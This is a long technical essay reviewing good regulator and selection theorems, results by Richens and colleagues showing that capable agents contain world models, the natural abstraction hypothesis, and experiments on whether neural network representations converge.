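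The theorem has three main assumptions. The regulator must act optimally on every task, and it must store as little information as this allows. The tasks must also be varied enough that, whenever two inputs x and x′ give different posteriors, the best action differs for at least one task. If the best action is always unique, then

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The proof compares the posteriors after x and x′. If they differ, some task calls for different actions, so the regulator has to store different summaries. If they are the same, every task has the same best action after x as after x′, so storing a difference would waste memory. M is therefore the posterior, up to relabelling.

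For example, let S be the hidden fair bit from earlier and X its two noisy copies, each right with probability 0.9. The probability that S is 1 is 0.988 if both copies are 1, 0.5 if they disagree, and 0.012 if both are 0. Later, someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays £1 if S is 1. If the price is always 60p, the regulator only has to remember whether both copies were 1, which takes 0.98 bits. If the price may be 40p or 60p, it has to distinguish all three posteriors. It can do this by remembering the number of ones, a sufficient statistic for S, which takes 1.50 bits, compared with 1.68 for the two copies.

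The example also shows that M need not contain much of a model. If each copy were right with probability 0.8, the posteriors would be 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06, but the memory would still hold the number of ones. Turning that number into a probability requires knowing how reliable the copies are, which M does not contain. The theorem also allows any relabelling, so M could be an encrypted version of the posterior.

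The result depends mostly on the assumption about varied tasks. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind follow almost immediately from the fact that the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic. For a single known task, a regulator needs only the value of each action, not a model of the environment. A commenter, evidently Wentworth, fully endorsed this criticism of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for "my own version".

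The theorem requires a regulator that is optimal and stores as little information as possible. Trained neural networks are not perfectly optimal, and ordinary training does not force them to minimize what they store. The theorem therefore does not show that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, although one reader of Wentworth's post took it to. Later theorems relax the optimality requirement. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives predictive memory from a limit on how far an agent's average performance falls below the best possible, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that observe only their own history.

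### How many bits control requires

A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains, covers regulators that are not optimal. Suppose S and Z are the states of the same system before and after the regulator acts. Then

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any rule blind to S could achieve from any starting distribution. A regulator that does better than B must share at least the difference with the system. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to pick up the sound in order to produce its inverse.

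In the post's example, a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the original string. A blind guess can merge at most two strings into one, so B is 1 bit. A player who always gets the output to be 00000 removes 5 bits of entropy, so they must share at least 4 bits of information with the string. However, having information doesn't guarantee control. A player who sees two of the five bits can lower the output entropy only to 4.64 bits, compared with 4.94 for the best blind guess.

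Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for a version without probabilities over the system's states. The world W and the regulator R are programs, and regulation succeeds if it lowers the Kolmogorov complexity of the world's output by some amount Δ. R contains a model of W if the two share algorithmic information, that is, if

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

is positive. If shorter programs are more likely in advance, the probability of a particular pair, given the regulated output, is at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) − Δ). Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

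That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the world outputs 1,000 random bits unless someone holds down an off switch, and the regulator only holds it down. Δ is then about 1,000 bits, although the regulator shares almost no information with the world. The bound makes this pair extremely improbable, but only because someone who has seen only the regulated output has no reason to expect such a complex world. If you have also seen the 1,000 random bits, every world that fits the evidence is about that complex, and the simple regulator is no less likely than one that contains a copy of the world.

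### Beliefs that an observer attributes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition of having a model to prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator, including a thermostat.

The agent has an internal state m, which determines its action, and the environment has a state w. At each step, the action and w determine the next environment state w′ and a sensor reading, and the reading and m determine the agent's next state m′. An observer chooses a set G of good pairs (m, w). The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset K that the system never leaves once it is in K. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or have full information to meet this definition, but the theorem applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

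The observer now interprets each internal state as a belief about the environment:

ψ(m) = all environment states w for which (m, w) is in K.

These beliefs must change as a reasoner's would. The new belief, ψ(m′), must include every environment state that could follow from a state in ψ(m), given the agent's action and the sensor reading. It may also include other states, since the agent is allowed to forget. Virgo and colleagues say that an agent has a model if an observer can assign it beliefs that obey this rule.

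The proof is short because K and ψ are two descriptions of the same thing. If the system never leaves K, then whenever w is in ψ(m), w′ is in ψ(m′), which is the rule for updating beliefs. Because K lies inside G, the observer can interpret the agent as always believing that its goal is satisfied.

A thermostat might switch the heater off when the room reaches 22 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C, with the goal of keeping the room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it cycles through six combinations of temperature and heater setting. If these form the set K, then "on" stands for the belief that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 °C, and "off" for the belief that it is 20, 21 or 22 °C. A reading of 20 °C gives the exact temperature, but the thermostat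 cannot retain most of this information because it has only two internal states.

The observer could also choose the largest possible K, which includes warmer starting temperatures. "On" would then stand for 19 to 24 °C and "off" for 20 to 25 °C. The thermostat and its goal are the same in both cases, but its beliefs differ. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

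Their theorem doesn't exclude trivial interpretations. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes. An observer can still interpret it as having a detailed model of the building, because the theorem uses the environment itself as the model and doesn't require the agent to store anything in particular. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change in complicated ways as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how closely the agent's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of this.

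The observer therefore supplies much of what Conant and Ashby hoped to find in the regulator. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, which set K to use and which environment the beliefs are about. The agent contributes its dynamics, which limit which interpretations work. The theorem doesn't guarantee that someone looking for a model inside a successful regulator will find more than a single state, which is all the doorstop has.

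## Selection theorems for world models

Wentworth's selection theorem programme aims at conclusions about what is inside the agent, whereas a doorstop can count as a good regulator when an observer supplies most of the model. A selection theorem has to specify a selection pressure, a class of environments and a kind of internal structure, which Wentworth calls a type signature. The type signature covers the agent's parts, such as a goal and a world model, what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying neurons or transistors. The environments matter because a structure that works in one can fail in another. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of a Pac-Man player, which can represent the world as an array of pixels because the screen shows everything it needs.

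The Kelly criterion is a simple example. Agents face a long series of independent even-money bets, each won with probability 0.6, and can stake any share of their wealth. Selection favours the agents who are richest after many rounds. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after 20 rounds is about 1 in 27,000. An agent that always stakes half its wealth loses about 3% per round in the long run, while one that stakes a fifth gains about 2%. Staking a fifth maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so agents that bet as if this were their goal will eventually hold nearly all the money. The theorem does not specify how they choose their stake.

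### Adapting to a changed environment

The two strongest results about world models come from researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model is a Bayes net whose arrows represent causes, so it also predicts the effects of interventions.

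The agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the reward, so the theorem covers diagnosing a patient but not treating one. The changes to the environment are local interventions, which set or shift a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred, and its expected reward must come within δ of the best possible.

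Suppose an agent guesses whether a road is icy, without seeing it, and scores a point if it is right. The chance of ice is 20%. Someone then ices the road with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, which makes the chance of ice q + 0.2(1 − q). This passes one half at q = 0.375, so a perfect agent switches its guess to ice there, and anyone who observes the switch can calculate the original 20% from it. If forcing the temperature below freezing moves the switch to q = 0.167, freezing must raise the chance of ice to 40%. Forcing a thermometer to show a low reading leaves the switch at 0.375, because the reading does not cause ice.

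The proof finds these switching points for every variable that influences the reward. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that this includes indirect causes because the agent has to know how the direct causes of its reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

One can recover the whole causal graph upstream of the reward, with its probabilities, from perfect agents. If the agents have a small regret δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose low-regret policies. The recovery theorem excludes some rare coincidences, such as a variable that no decision depends on because it changes the reward's spread but not its average.

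The required range of changes is very wide, since it includes every mixture of local interventions, even on variables the agent can't observe. The agent also gets a description of each change as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes this input, so the agent has to infer its situation from its own history and keep any information about the world in memory. The paper also credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the 2024 result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

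### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

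A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals chain simple ones into sequences and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine in these five steps, or find an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth N, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable P(success).

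Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed with probability p = 0.3. An observer who sees only the robot's choices can estimate p as follows.

1. Fix a number of attempts n and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can step left and then succeed in at most k of n attempts, or step right and then succeed in more than k.
3. Record only whether it first steps left or right.
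4. Raise k from zero until the robot steps left. Call this value k\* and estimate p as k\*/n.

The robot can't improve its odds after its first step, because it has unlimited time to return to the cup and each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever it does in between. For n = 10, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore steps right at k = 2 and left at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the robot may take the worse alternative whenever that alternative's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. The smallest k at which it steps left can then be 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

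A goal with n attempts has depth N = 2n + 1, and the general bound is

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.048 of the truth. If the agent can handle goals with 10,000 attempts, the estimate is within 0.015 even when the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Rare events are harder to recover. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound for p = 0.01 is 0.0105, larger than p itself, so an agent can meet the condition without knowing about many unlikely transitions.

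The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal, but not how likely. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and any single transition probability in that world could take any value. Richens and colleagues concluded that no procedure can extract even a rough bound on the transition probabilities from these choices.

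### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on random walks of different lengths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

| Steps of training data | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
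|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, yet the error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A baseline for judging these errors is to estimate zero for every transition, and the error of that baseline depends on how the average is taken. The appendix describes an average over all combinations of state, action and next state. On that average, the baseline would have an error of 0.05, and only the best-trained agents would have a lower one. If the average covers only transitions that can occur, the baseline would have an error of at least 0.2.

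The agents also had explicit world models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with the estimates, while the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist. Testing it on agents trained without an explicit model would be more informative.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

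*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in which they can try out actions. In the 1940s Edward Tolman found that after learning a maze, rats could take shortcuts they had never walked. Whether language models have such a model remains contested.

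The 2025 theorem concerns something weaker than Craik's model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy, the complete rule that assigns actions to histories and goals, determines the transition probabilities. They state that this does not show the agent uses a model for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The conference version, by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), is titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is closer than "need" to what they proved, provided it means only that someone could compute the model from the policy.

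An agent could be just a table listing the right first step for every goal in the recovery procedure. The experimental world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 100 thresholds for each, the table needs 200,000 entries. It contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although it predicts nothing and never compares two plans. Each entry shows whether a transition probability is above a threshold k/n, so it is unsurprising that the probabilities can be recovered from the table.

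The best reply is that a general agent has to handle far more goals than these. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could list them all, and an agent with limited memory would have to compute its answers from something more compact, most obviously a model of the world. This is a good argument, but it depends on a memory limit that the theorem does not assume.

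Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be present in a network's activations, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations across all goals taken together. While the network pursues a single goal, its activations need only determine the next action, so a researcher who examines them then may find a single comparison and no general model.

However, the procedure doesn't require access to a network's internals or a separate probe trained for each agent. Richens and colleagues hope to use extracted models to check the plans of AI systems that act in domains people don't understand. This would require a much more efficient method, because the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states. With a million states and five actions, there are five trillion transitions.

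Extracting a world model from an agent's policy would also require independent evidence that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet the regret condition in the real world, one can construct a false world in which the same policy does meet it. An observer can't tell from the policy alone which world is real. Richens and colleagues accept a version of this point, since their procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, true or not, if the agent is competent only by the standards of those beliefs.

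*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) questions the assumption of many goals, since agents in reinforcement learning usually maximise a single reward. It calculates how much one optimal policy reveals about the environment. Suppose there are n states and m actions, and nothing known in advance favours any action in any state. By symmetry, all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be optimal, so learning the optimal one provides n log₂ m bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. If five states can follow each state-action pair, listing them for every pair would take about 1,400 bits, so an agent's policy can be optimal for one goal and still reveal very little about its environment.

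### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half. The choices of an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives reveal nothing, yet it always has at least half the best chance of success, because the two alternatives' chances add up to one. Below that limit the recovery works with a somewhat larger error. In the example with p = 0.3, 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

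Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The agent can be asked to choose between reaching s′ on each of r attempts and avoiding it on all n attempts. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, a perfect agent chooses to reach s′ when r = 2 (probability 0.09 against 0.028) but not when r = 3 (0.027 against 0.028). These two choices alone place p between 0.245 and 0.302.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. After its first step, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all its attempts, perhaps without knowing that it has succeeded. It needs knowledge only to choose that first step, and may have had no way to acquire that knowledge by observation. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and might fail if slow success counted for less. It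 is an open question which transitions one could still recover from goals about observations.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* treats hidden states in a way closer to ordinary experience, by having the agent use its past observations to bet on what it will observe if it takes certain actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals little about the agent's probabilities, since an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 makes the same bet as one that gives it 0.9. We can estimate the probability more closely by offering a choice between betting on rain and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. Such bets can be about the next observation alone, so the narrow set of goals hides the short-sighted agent's model as much as the short horizon does.

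The same approach yields a result about memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that stores both histories in the same way must bet the same way after each, so on average it wins half the time when it could have won 90% of the time, a regret of 44%. An agent with low average regret on such bets therefore can't often confuse the two histories. Unlike the 2025 theorem, this result assumes only good average performance, so it also applies to agents that fail completely on a few tasks.

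The conclusion applies only to distinctions that the bets test. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and store only the distinctions those bets require, their memories match, up to relabelling. This is the kind of convergence theorem Wentworth hopes for, but the choice of bets determines which distinctions the agents share.

The goal-based results also recover less causal information than the 2024 theorem. Transition probabilities predict an action's effects but don't generally determine whether one part of a state causes another at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

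### Good performance and what training finds

All these theorems assume an agent that already performs well. The programme's claims about what evolution and machine learning produce require two further steps.

The first is to show that training reaches the required performance. A network trained on a narrow set of tasks may have high regret on the goals the theorem uses, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The Richens results are more useful here than the older coherence theorems because they cover imperfect agents and show how the error grows with regret. An experimenter could measure a trained agent's regret and calculate what the bound guarantees.

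The second step is harder because a giant lookup table and a planner with an explicit model can follow the same policy, and a theorem about the policy alone can't distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, the learning rule and the starting point. For example, some trained transformers represent beliefs linearly, although optimal prediction did not require them to.

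johnswentworth allowed for theorems about "broad" optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect performance, or about most optima. If every broad optimum contained an explicit world model, one would only have to show that training tends to find broad optima. None of the results above has this form. In a comment on the post, Linda Linsefors offered an example that starts from learning instead. She and her co-authors took standard learning algorithms, placed them in environments where the outcome depends on the agent's probabilities as well as its action, and proved results about how they behave. Wentworth agreed that this was a selection theorem.

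DragonGod wanted the programme to cover everything that optimisation processes produce. He compared selection theorems to computer science results about how an algorithm's running time grows for very large inputs, regardless of the machine running it. Properties that hold in the limit are often easier to prove, and they should become more reliable as systems grow. But even in the limit, a planner and a lookup table can both perform perfectly.

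The programme needs different kinds of theorem for different purposes. Theorems about near-optimal behaviour are enough to show that a generally capable system's behaviour must carry information about its world. But johnswentworth also wanted to find agents and their goals by looking inside trained networks, which requires theorems about what training produces. The hoped-for theorem that selected systems use natural abstractions requires them too.

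## What the natural latent theorems prove and what the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

Nobody has yet proved that successful systems will use natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem shows only that if a natural latent exists, it translates between minds that meet the theorem's conditions. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires that such latents exist for everyday things like trees and windows, and that minds learn them.

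In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner divided the hypothesis into nine claims. One is the background claim that our universe allows good summaries. Four are about which abstractions minds learn, and four are about how to describe those abstractions mathematically.

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| 0. Our universe allows good compact summaries | Many examples; some version of the claim is uncontroversial |
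| 1a. Most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions | Intuition and mixed experiments; the translation theorem helps only where natural latents exist |
| 1b. These abstractions form a roughly discrete set | Intuition |
| 1c. Most general minds can learn all of them | Intuition and human examples |
| 1d. Humans and machine learning models both use them | Experiments on a limited range of concepts |
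| 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Intuition, plus proof sketches that connect several definitions |
| 2b. Resampling or minimal latents capture redundant information | Proof sketches with gaps |
| 2c. Most information in our universe is not redundant | Physical intuition |
| 2d. Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | Physical intuition |

The human examples for 1c are concepts like snow. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples. For 1d, researchers have found human chess concepts inside the chess-playing network AlphaZero. Chan, Lang and Jenner also list evidence against convergence, such as networks that have the same architecture and data order but learn different representations of the same mathematical task.

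The claim of discreteness (1b) rules out a continuous range of slightly different, equally useful concepts. If it were false, one mind might track a gear's speed of rotation ω and its temperature T, while another tracks only ω²T, and a third only ω²T^1.1. The uniqueness of natural latents doesn't exclude such a range. If the pair (ω, T) is a natural latent over patches of the gear, so is (ωT, T), because each pair determines the other.

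### Which latents exist and which ones minds learn

The best argument for discreteness comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Wentworth's work and was unimpressed by most of the mathematics. Suppose you want to predict the velocity of particle 57 in a box of gas a long time from now. Once you know the average energy per particle, you can do better only if you know the starting conditions in extreme detail and can simulate the whole gas. A somewhat more intelligent mind therefore wouldn't find a slightly better concept than energy. Soares hopes that the concepts of tree and window resemble energy in this respect, but does not think anyone has shown it.

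The theorems give no reason to expect that "tree" has small mediation and redundancy errors. Soares made a similar complaint about the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which describes what follows if a small summary exists. He thought the existence of the summary was what needed explaining.

Even if natural latents are common, minds need not learn the same ones. Adragna, a reader of this work, pointed out that any dataset seems to contain a huge number of them. All dogs share the information in "dog", but three-legged grey dogs share that and more, and the same goes for any other group. Twenty dogs form more than a million groups of two or more. The translation theorem applies to each group that has a natural latent, but it doesn't predict which groups a mind will notice. Wentworth and Lorell's customer and bartender story avoids this problem by assuming that drinks of different kinds share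 no information.

The later natural latent theorems did answer one of Soares's criticisms, because they cover finite cases. He had objected that Wentworth's theorem about redundancy works only with infinitely many variables, but the world contains only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover finite cases.

### Encoding and the choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that information theory alone can't express the intuitive claim that different minds' concepts will be recognisably the same. Their example is a one-way permutation, a rule f that rearranges a set of strings and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Since f(x) determines x, the mutual information between them is as large as it can be. If a person's concept is x and a machine's is f(x), the two count as the same concept under the theorems, with different labels, but someone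 who finds f(x) inside the machine can't in practice work out x.

Wentworth fully agreed, and said in 2023 that encoding had been his main subject for the previous month. The 2025 theorems still measure everything in bits, so the objection applies to them too. The objection matters most to people who hope to find human concepts inside neural networks, because they need a translation they can carry out.

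The results also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles move along a line and are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The side is not redundant in that description, because it can be determined from the centre of mass but not from the distance.

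Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred physical division, because nearby things interact directly and distant things don't. He argued that an agent's senses won't normally scramble together five distant patches of space, and that how one describes the inside of each patch makes no difference. Jenner objected that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, yet the centre of mass depends on every particle. A long series of local changes to overlapping patches can also add up to a change that mixes the whole system.

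Locality is a good reason to prefer some ways of dividing the data over others when the data are measurements at points in space. It helps less with a concept like "dog", because the observables are individual dogs, which a mind must already have picked out from their surroundings.

### Minds with different goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a system with unlimited memory can use a giant lookup table instead of concepts.

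To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a game on a 6 × 6 pixel grid. Two systems have the same senses, limits on program length and ability to flip pixels between black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square and white pixels around the rim. Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "rim". If the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that identical minds share concepts.

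Wentworth accepted only the condition about surroundings. Minds with different senses can still converge on the same abstractions if they are capable enough, as when humans learned to use infrared and radio waves. Their goals may differ too, as long as those goals reward general-purpose ability and the minds achieve it. A less capable or more specialised mind will use only some of the natural abstractions. Reasoning without any of them is possible, but it takes exponentially more computation or data.

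The pixel game is a weak counterexample to this version. The pixels start in a random configuration, so if they are independent, their only natural latent is a constant. The theory therefore doesn't predict that either system will find "top half" in them. As one commenter noted, the categories come from the scoring rules. If both systems played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

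Harwood's honeybee example is harder to dismiss. Bees dance to signal where nectar is, and humans can understand the dances, but only after years of deliberate study. Harwood objects that it is misleading to say minds converge naturally if one mind has to set out to learn another's concepts. The example supports the claim that general minds can learn the same abstractions (1c) more than the claim that they do (1a).

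### One physics or many

Wentworth holds that a few numbers, such as energy and volume, summarise a gas because of what gases are like, whatever kind of mind observes them. There is a philosophical objection to this even for gases. Deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles is the standard example of reducing one physical theory to another, but it requires someone to choose how coarsely to group the microscopic states, and also to assume that the universe began with very low entropy. The steps between other theories can be less smooth still. In the limit that connects quantum and classical physics, the kinds of things the theory describes change abruptly.

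On this view, physics is a collection of theories that each work at their own scale. Minds that observe the world at different scales could therefore have different concepts that are equally useful to them. For example, a creature that lived and acted within the first billionth of a second after a gas was disturbed would need to know much more about the gas than its energy.

This objection does not affect the translation theorem, which requires only that two models agree about particular observables. A patchwork is also compatible with the claim that general minds can learn the same abstractions, since humans use both thermodynamics and quantum mechanics without fully unifying them. The objection is strongest as a warning about evidence. Today's networks may agree because they share training data, which is mostly photographs, text and code that people made at human scales, with instruments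 that people designed.

### Do neural networks converge?

Chan, Lang and Jenner worried in 2023 that Wentworth's project, which was meant to test the hypothesis, still had no major experiments almost two years after he announced it. Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. He said he used experiments to find the right theory, not to build a defensible case for others. Most of the evidence about convergence has therefore come from people outside his programme.

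Much of it concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's caption. The score was the average share of the ten images whose captions were among the ten captions. More capable language models had higher scores.

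Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers, which raises the best score among them. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions, recalculated the best match many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

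They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

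Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. With millions to choose from, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. They kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the collection:

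| Images and captions to search | Overlap between a vision and a language model |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. With newer language models, the original trend levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge but partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

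Two later papers disagree about which kind of convergence holds up. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with links of the shortest possible total length. More capable models shared more of these links, which You, Jang and colleagues took as evidence of convergence in global structure. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

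Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour test. They also found a problem with the correction for chance, which turned a trend of 0.68 in CKA into one of −0.85 in the LLaMA family of language models, largely because it was applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared middle layers or last layers instead, the trend kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

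Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in the table at least partly to the finer scale of the test, since ten neighbours out of 15 million cover much shorter distances than ten out of 1,024. But in a control that Koepke and colleagues had already run, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Two networks can therefore share many neighbours at this finer scale, but vision models paired with language models did not.

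Some of the similarity has nothing to do with learning about the world, because networks with similar designs can process the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems that they reasoned about badly.

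*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and proposes studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

All these experiments mainly test whether different systems learn overlapping abstractions (1a). So far, vision and language models overlap on broad categories but mostly not on finer distinctions. The results provide little evidence about discreteness (1b), because two networks that tracked slightly different blends of speed and temperature would still have most neighbours in common. Neighbour overlap and CKA also don't measure mediation or redundancy, so high scores don't show that the shared concepts are natural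 latents.

### What training selects

A reader of the 2023 review pointed out that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, which would establish how much data and computation a learner requires to find a given abstraction. The natural latent theorems assume that the minds have already learned their models.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang) provides part of a theory for a very simple case. It studies deep linear networks, whose layers can only multiply and add, placed between two fixed transformations. Most solutions that minimise the error do not have matching representations. Yet if two such networks train by stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

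The networks match because training in small random steps adds a slight hidden penalty that only the matching solutions minimise. Ziyin and Chuang identify six ways to break the match, including training the networks on unrelated data and using the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness.

Shi and colleagues proved a complementary result about a linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Under idealised training without randomness, the starting weights determine part of the final geometry. Two runs with different starting weights therefore produce different distances, however much data they receive. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference as the amount of data grows. When Shi and colleagues tested their theorems on networks that did not meet the assumptions, several predictions failed.

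Starting weights also matter in more realistic networks. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) trained small image networks on pictures of objects that varied in shape and colour. By its measure, the networks represented these properties more abstractly if they had more layers and started with smaller weights.

These results partly support Harwood's side of the argument, since convergence depends on details of the learner as well as on the world. They also suggest that these details can be fairly ordinary, such as random training steps or weight decay. None of the proofs involves natural latents or covers a network like those in use today.

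### What would count against the hypothesis

Harwood complained that when he pointed to minds that do not share concepts, defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) would agree with him but not treat it as evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that if capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment had different goals or constraints and failed to converge, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH". Another defender considered the hypothesis true only under restricted assumptions, and would count a failure of different AI systems to converge as evidence against it.

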